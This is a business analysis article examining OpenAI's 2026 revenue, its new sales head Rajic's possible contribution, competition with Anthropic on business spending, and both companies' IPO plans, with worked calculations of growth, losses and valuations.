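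Ramp does not publish how much its customers spend with each company, and it declined to give TechCrunch the amounts, sharing only percentages. These show whose sales are growing faster, but not whose are larger. In August Kharazian said OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic so far that quarter. He credited GPT-5.6 Sol, which developers increasingly preferred, and said Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed, partly because of its price. The article's headline, which translates as "OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic among business users", is misleading because OpenAI was ahead only in growth.

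Spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use, rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October. If their total revenues grew at those rates every month, OpenAI would need nearly three years to close the 70% gap between the reported third-quarter figures, or about a year to close the 21% gap on a gross basis. These are not forecasts, since growth in this market can change completely when a new model comes out.

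Ramp's most encouraging finding for OpenAI, which Forlini reported in September, was that Astra had overtaken Fable in business spending. That compares only one model from each company. Anthropic also sells Opus, at less than half Fable's price per token, and the cheaper Sonnet. If, for example, businesses spent $30 million on Astra, $25 million on Fable and $40 million on Opus, Astra would lead Fable, but Anthropic would have taken in more than twice as much as OpenAI from those three models. The finding is good evidence that OpenAI had a competitive top model again, but it does not establish that OpenAI had passed Anthropic in total business spending.

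In October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to overtake Anthropic among businesses without winning over software developers, who tend to choose tools by trying them. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Rajic's team may find these departments easier to win because fewer of them have settled on a supplier. But Kharazian expects many of these departments to choose cheaper models, which would limit the revenue from them.

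OpenAI and Anthropic also face new competition. Only 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, in October, but that was up 2.2 percentage points in a month. If SpaceXAI takes developers away from Anthropic, OpenAI could reach Brockman's goal without increasing its own sales.

### Two million businesses

OpenAI's own count of more than two million business customers is even less informative than Ramp's index about who is winning. It leaves out how much those businesses spend, how many also pay Anthropic, and how many have almost stopped using what they bought. The rounding also obscures growth. OpenAI was claiming one million business customers in November 2025, according to an article reposted by 1001rss, but if the number doubled in the year to August 2026, it was already about one million in August 2025.

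Anthropic's figures show how little a large number of customers can be worth. Besides its 11,900 large customers, it has about 40 million smaller ones, presumably including individual subscribers. In the year to September the averages were roughly:

Large customers: $26.1 billion ÷ 11,900 ≈ $2.2 million each

Smaller customers: $9.2 billion ÷ 40 million = $230 each

One large customer was worth as much as 9,500 small ones. If each of the million businesses that OpenAI added paid $1,500 a year, enough for a handful of subscriptions, OpenAI would take in $1.5 billion. Anthropic would get the same amount from about 700 of its large customers. The two companies' customer counts can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's count covers businesses and Anthropic's 40 million seems to cover everyone who pays.

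Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 21% of its third-quarter revenue, or $3.6 billion. Had they moved half of that spending to OpenAI at the same prices, Anthropic's lead would have shrunk from $7 billion to $3.4 billion. Customers do sometimes move this large a share of their spending. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Other Anthropic customers that feel threatened by its new products would be good prospects for OpenAI's sales team.

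### How to judge the new team

The best test would compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's net revenue from customers that spend at least $100,000 a year. That measure would exclude consumers and the small businesses that sign up online, include the large enterprises missing from Ramp's data, and rise only if customers used what they had bought. OpenAI doesn't publish this figure, but it may when it files for its IPO, since investors will want to compare it with Anthropic's.

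OpenAI should also report how much its existing customers increase their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, even after some left. Most of its growth therefore seems to have come from existing customers. If the same is true of OpenAI, Rajic's customer success staff could matter more than the salespeople who find new accounts.

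Even these figures could be misleading. A better model can raise spending without the sales team's help, and a price cut can push a loyal customer's spending below the $100,000 threshold. Looking at months without a major release or price cut would help.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to emphasise different measures. Anthropic looks better on gross revenue, large customers and Ramp's index, while OpenAI looks better on recent growth and the number of people and businesses it serves. OpenAI chooses to report net revenue, but the grossed-up figure is more flattering when investors compare it with Anthropic. Adoption is also an easier goal for OpenAI than revenue. It needs about four more businesses in every hundred to draw level on Ramp's count, but would need billions of dollars more each quarter to match Anthropic's revenue.

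## What has happened to revenue since Rajic arrived

OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the weeks around Rajic's arrival and then stopped growing. Most of the increase came before he started work on 24 August.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion |
| End of September | About $50 billion |
| End of November | About $50 billion |

PYMNTS reported the August figure in *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Dina reported that OpenAI itself gave investors the September figure, which is the corrected number, not the $70 billion that counted partner sales gross. The November figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The sources also said it was about 20% below OpenAI's expectations.

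OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. This is consistent with the Journal's report, because the third quarter ended before the flat period began. OpenAI also said its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". But advertising was bringing in less than $1 billion a year in August, so even doubling since then would have added only about 2% to total revenue.

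### Why the figures don't add up to the quarterly total

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second. At the end of September, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $50 billion. This is higher than the $40 billion that four such quarters would make because the quarterly total also includes July, when sales were lower.

Suppose annualized revenue rose steadily from about $33 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. The average would be $41.5 billion, and a quarter of a year at that rate would bring in:

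$41.5 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $10.4 billion

That is close to the reported total, and rounding or OpenAI's method could explain the difference. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent use. A few busy weeks after a product launch would therefore raise the figure for the whole year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

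The same arithmetic could make the fourth quarter look better than it is. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion until the end of December, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion that quarter. It could then report 25% growth over the third quarter, even though sales had not risen since September.

A flat fourth quarter would also bring revenue for the whole of 2026 to about $35 billion:

$5.7 billion + $6.7 billion + $10 billion + $12.5 billion = $34.9 billion

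OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion this year and $105 billion next year, according to a brief on the Chinese financial site 中财网, which gives no source for the forecasts. To earn $105 billion in 2027, starting from a rate of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 11% every month. Revenue grew faster than that in July, but more slowly in the spring and hardly at all in the autumn.

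### Losses

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter from $10.1 billion in the second, Dina reported, citing documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Adjusted costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion | +$4.1 billion |
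| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | +$0.8 billion |

Landymore gives a larger operating loss for the quarter, $13.5 billion, which is probably the figure before adjustments. Companies often exclude stock-based pay from an adjusted loss, but it is unclear what OpenAI excluded. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

Rajic has little control over most of these costs, but he can affect how profitable new sales are. A salesperson who wins a bank's business with a large discount adds to revenue, but also adds to OpenAI's loss if the bank pays less than OpenAI spends running the models for it.

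OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last nearly three years at this year's rate, so OpenAI doesn't need to go public immediately.

### When enterprise revenue passed half

OpenAI executives announced more than once that most revenue came from business customers, so reports give different impressions of when the company reached that point. Friar told shareholders this on 14 August, according to IT之家. Brockman said much the same at a Wall Street Journal conference in California on 4 November, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, places the change in the third quarter, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work.

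These accounts are compatible. The third quarter began on 1 July, so enterprise revenue probably moved ahead in July or early August. Friar announced the milestone ten days before Rajic started, though someone who read only about Brockman's remarks might credit Rajic with it.

Enterprise revenue kept growing after that. If it made up about 45% of the total in June, it was running at roughly $15 billion a year. Doubling over the quarter would have taken it to $30 billion, or 60% of September's total, while all other revenue would have grown only from about $18 billion to $20 billion. On these estimates, business customers supplied nearly nine-tenths of the quarter's growth.

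### Rajic's 38 days

Rajic was in post for at most 8 days in August and 30 in September:

38 days ÷ 92 days in the quarter ≈ 41%

But he can't take credit for 41% of the growth, because so much of it came early. Annualized revenue had risen 35% in the quarter by about 20 August, according to a Wallstreetcn headline about a staff meeting with Friar, listed under 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. That would have taken it from $33 billion to about $45 billion, leaving only about $5 billion of the quarter's $17 billion increase for the last six weeks, nearly all of which Rajic worked.

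Rajic probably contributed little even to that $5 billion. Dina reported that Bloomberg credited new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* pointed to demand for newer models and enterprise products. Both outlets relied on people familiar with the results, who may have repeated OpenAI's explanation. But growth picked up in July, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which supports that explanation.

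The price cuts are a less convincing explanation for the whole quarter. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on 30 July, according to 智东西, and left the price of its top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged. That was too late to affect July's growth. The cuts could have helped in August and September, but customers would have needed to use Luna five times as much to keep revenue from it level.

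Large contracts also take time to close. A nine-month sale Rajic's team began on his first day would close in late May 2027. Work on most of the contracts OpenAI signed in September must have begun under Dresser. Rajic could have approved a discount or helped close a nearly finished deal, but he had no time to hire and train many people. The appointment of McCarthy, his head of worldwide sales, became public only two weeks before the quarter ended.

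### The flat autumn

Rajic was in the job throughout October and November, so critics have a better case for blaming him for the lack of growth in those months than supporters have for crediting him with September's results. But by the end of November he had been there for only 99 days, and negotiations for most of the large contracts OpenAI signed in the autumn would have begun before he arrived.

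The Journal's sources mainly blamed OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, which Rajic has little control over as head of sales. Some early testers disliked it. One wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised its ability to operate a computer.

Forlini also described growing competition from Google's Neon and Amazon's Ergo. Neither can explain much of the pause, because Google released Neon in the second half of November and Amazon released Ergo after the month ended.

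Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026), which also draws on the Journal. This is further evidence against blaming the sales team, since Rajic's staff don't sell to people who use ChatGPT at home. A problem that affected both groups probably came from the product or from competitors.

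Landymore reported that insiders told the Journal revenue had stalled because customers had not increased their spending, which does concern Rajic's department. The customer success staff might have persuaded some companies to use OpenAI's models for new tasks despite the poor reviews. Reorganisation may also have distracted the staff, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

The missed target bears more directly on what OpenAI hired Rajic to do. If $50 billion was 20% too low, OpenAI had been aiming for about $62.5 billion:

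$50 billion ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 billion

If that was the target for the end of December, OpenAI would have to grow by 25% in one month to reach it, more than it grew in July. It is unclear when OpenAI set the target or whether Rajic helped. If he approved it in September, it was a poor start for someone known for reliable forecasts, but if OpenAI set it before he arrived, the miss is part of the problem he was hired to solve.

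### Why investors want predictable revenue

People who buy shares in an IPO pay mostly for money the company has not yet earned. When they are less sure about future sales, they usually offer a lower price to make up for the risk.

OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. At that price, investors would be paying $25 for each dollar of annualized revenue:

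$1.25 trillion ÷ $50 billion = 25

If investors valued every missing dollar the same way, a $12.5 billion shortfall in annualized revenue would reduce OpenAI's value by more than $300 billion. Investors don't follow such a simple rule, and they might forgive a bad quarter if they expected the next model to sell well. But the example shows why they care about forecasts even when revenue is high.

Sales forecasts also affect costs, because OpenAI has to arrange computing capacity long before it knows how much customers will use. If it pays for enough capacity to serve $62.5 billion of annual sales and gets $50 billion, it can't simply return the excess. If it orders too little, it may have to turn customers away. Better forecasts would help with both problems, although a sales checklist could not have predicted how developers would react to GPT-6.2.

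### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI must make its S-1 public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The document has to include several years of audited accounts and a discussion of why revenue and costs changed. Managers must also describe trends they expect to affect future results. If sales stalled because customers disliked a model, OpenAI would probably have to explain that.

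The rules would settle some of the disputes about OpenAI's numbers. The SEC requires companies that publish an adjusted loss to show how it differs from the ordinary one, so investors would learn what accounts for the difference between $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. It also expects companies that use a measure such as annualized revenue to define it and explain how they calculate it. OpenAI would also have to describe how it counts partner sales and disclose whether any customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue.

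Accounting rules also require companies to report contracted revenue they have not yet earned. This would only partly help investors judge how predictable OpenAI's sales are, because companies can leave out contracts of a year or less and many usage-based charges, which may make up much of what OpenAI sells.

OpenAI would not have to publish a sales forecast. Companies rarely put one in an S-1, partly because investors can sue if it proves misleading. Analysts would make their own forecasts from the accounts and what executives told them. Once the shares were trading, investors would compare each set of results with those forecasts, and Rajic would have to help OpenAI avoid falling short of them.

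### How Anthropic's listing went

Anthropic went public first. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. By 4 December they were at about $120, 45% above the IPO price.

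Sources disagree on what this made Anthropic worth. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the close. CBS News put the value at more than $2 trillion at the peak price, which implies about $1.7 trillion at the close. The CBS figure is probably higher because it includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued.

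Anthropic's IPO is encouraging for OpenAI because it shows that investors will put enormous sums into an AI company, even in a weak market. But Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and had nearly stopped losing money. Landymore puts Anthropic's valuation at the IPO at $1.5 trillion. We can compare this with OpenAI's valuation in its private funding round by dividing each company's valuation by four times its third-quarter revenue.

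| | Valuation | Third-quarter revenue × 4 | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its IPO | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, own method | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |
| OpenAI, gross estimate | $1.25 trillion | $56 billion | 22 |

The last row uses the rough estimate of $14 billion for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, counted the way Anthropic counts its own. On that basis, OpenAI was asking investors to pay about as much per dollar of revenue as they had paid for Anthropic. Investors could reasonably want to pay less, since OpenAI was losing far more money and had stopped growing.

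### OpenAI's plans for its own listing

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 but has not announced a date, and its executives have become less hopeful of listing sooner. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or earlier if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman then said it would list in 2027 and called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 4 November, Brockman told an interviewer he thought OpenAI would be ready to go public the following year (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备*).

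The postponement made private funding more important. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had been raising money faster to take advantage of its recent growth. That became harder when the growth stopped. By early December OpenAI was struggling to complete the $20 billion round, even though it had already lowered the amount and valuation it was seeking.

The $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% above the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI earlier in the year, and more than the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted from an IPO. However, it is only an asking price until enough investors agree to it.

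### The instruction to put revenue first

On 3 December Brockman told staff in a memo that revenue would replace the number of users as OpenAI's most important measure. Bloomberg reported the memo the next day, and Constantin and 凤凰网科技 credit Bloomberg. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, also credits CNBC.

Brockman called the new measure "time-discounted revenue", meaning future revenue reduced according to how long OpenAI has to wait for it. The usual formula is:

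Value today = future revenue ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The measure can favour a slower project over a quicker one, depending on the discount rate. Suppose one project would bring in $100 million after one year and another $150 million after three. At a rate of 10%, the slower project is worth more today, about $113 million against $91 million. At 25%, the quicker one is worth more, $80 million against about $77 million. Reports of the memo don't include a rate, but Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for results within a period such as six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

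OpenAI still plans to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, and Brockman said it would keep investing in longer-term projects such as drug development. Only 100 million of those users pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网科技, so OpenAI could raise revenue considerably by persuading more of them to subscribe.

Brockman objected to "proxy metrics" such as weekly users because they only lead to revenue after another step. Managers in Rajic's tradition count first meetings and product demonstrations, which also only lead to revenue after another step, so by the memo's reasoning those shouldn't become goals in themselves.

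The new measure also ignores costs. Staff who wanted only to increase revenue could offer discounts that lost money on every sale. Brockman partly addressed this by telling staff that using computing power more efficiently would leave more of it to earn revenue. Still, a measure based on profit would have been a better safeguard.

The memo went out on the day the Journal reported that revenue had stalled. Brockman presumably already knew about the slowdown, so the memo may have been a response to it, but OpenAI also had reason to prepare for an IPO regardless of its latest sales figures. The change will make Rajic's own effect harder to measure, because engineers and product managers may also contribute to any growth in revenue.

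### Which figures would show his effect

Four narrower measures would be a better guide to Rajic's work in 2027 than total revenue, which depends too much on new models.

Companies that signed one-year contracts in Rajic's first autumn will decide in late 2027 whether to renew. OpenAI should measure renewals in dollars as well as customers. If 90 of 100 equal-sized customers renew but each spends 20% less, OpenAI keeps 90% of the customers but only 72% of the revenue. Pay-as-you-go customers have no contract to renew, so OpenAI would have to check whether they were still spending a year later.

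Growth in spending by existing customers is where revenue fell short in the autumn, and it should respond sooner than new contracts do. A better model would also raise it, so OpenAI should compare customers who have a salesperson with similar ones who don't. If spending rose 30% in the first group and 25% in the second, the sales staff could account for at most about five percentage points. Their effect might be smaller still, because OpenAI probably assigns salespeople to the customers it expects to grow.

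The autumn shortfall of about 20% gives Rajic a baseline for forecast accuracy. Missing by 5% in each quarter of 2027 would be a clear improvement. But an executive can also improve accuracy by setting easy targets, so it should be judged alongside growth. Only people inside OpenAI can see most of its forecasts, although some have leaked.

**Seller turnover.** Rajic's method involves dismissing weak salespeople early, so turnover will probably rise at first. OpenAI would need to count dismissals and resignations separately, and check how many people in each group had been meeting their targets. If 100 salespeople left in a year and 80 had been selling very little, Rajic could argue that the method was working. If half had been selling well, OpenAI would be losing people it needed, and their customers would have to get used to a new salesperson.
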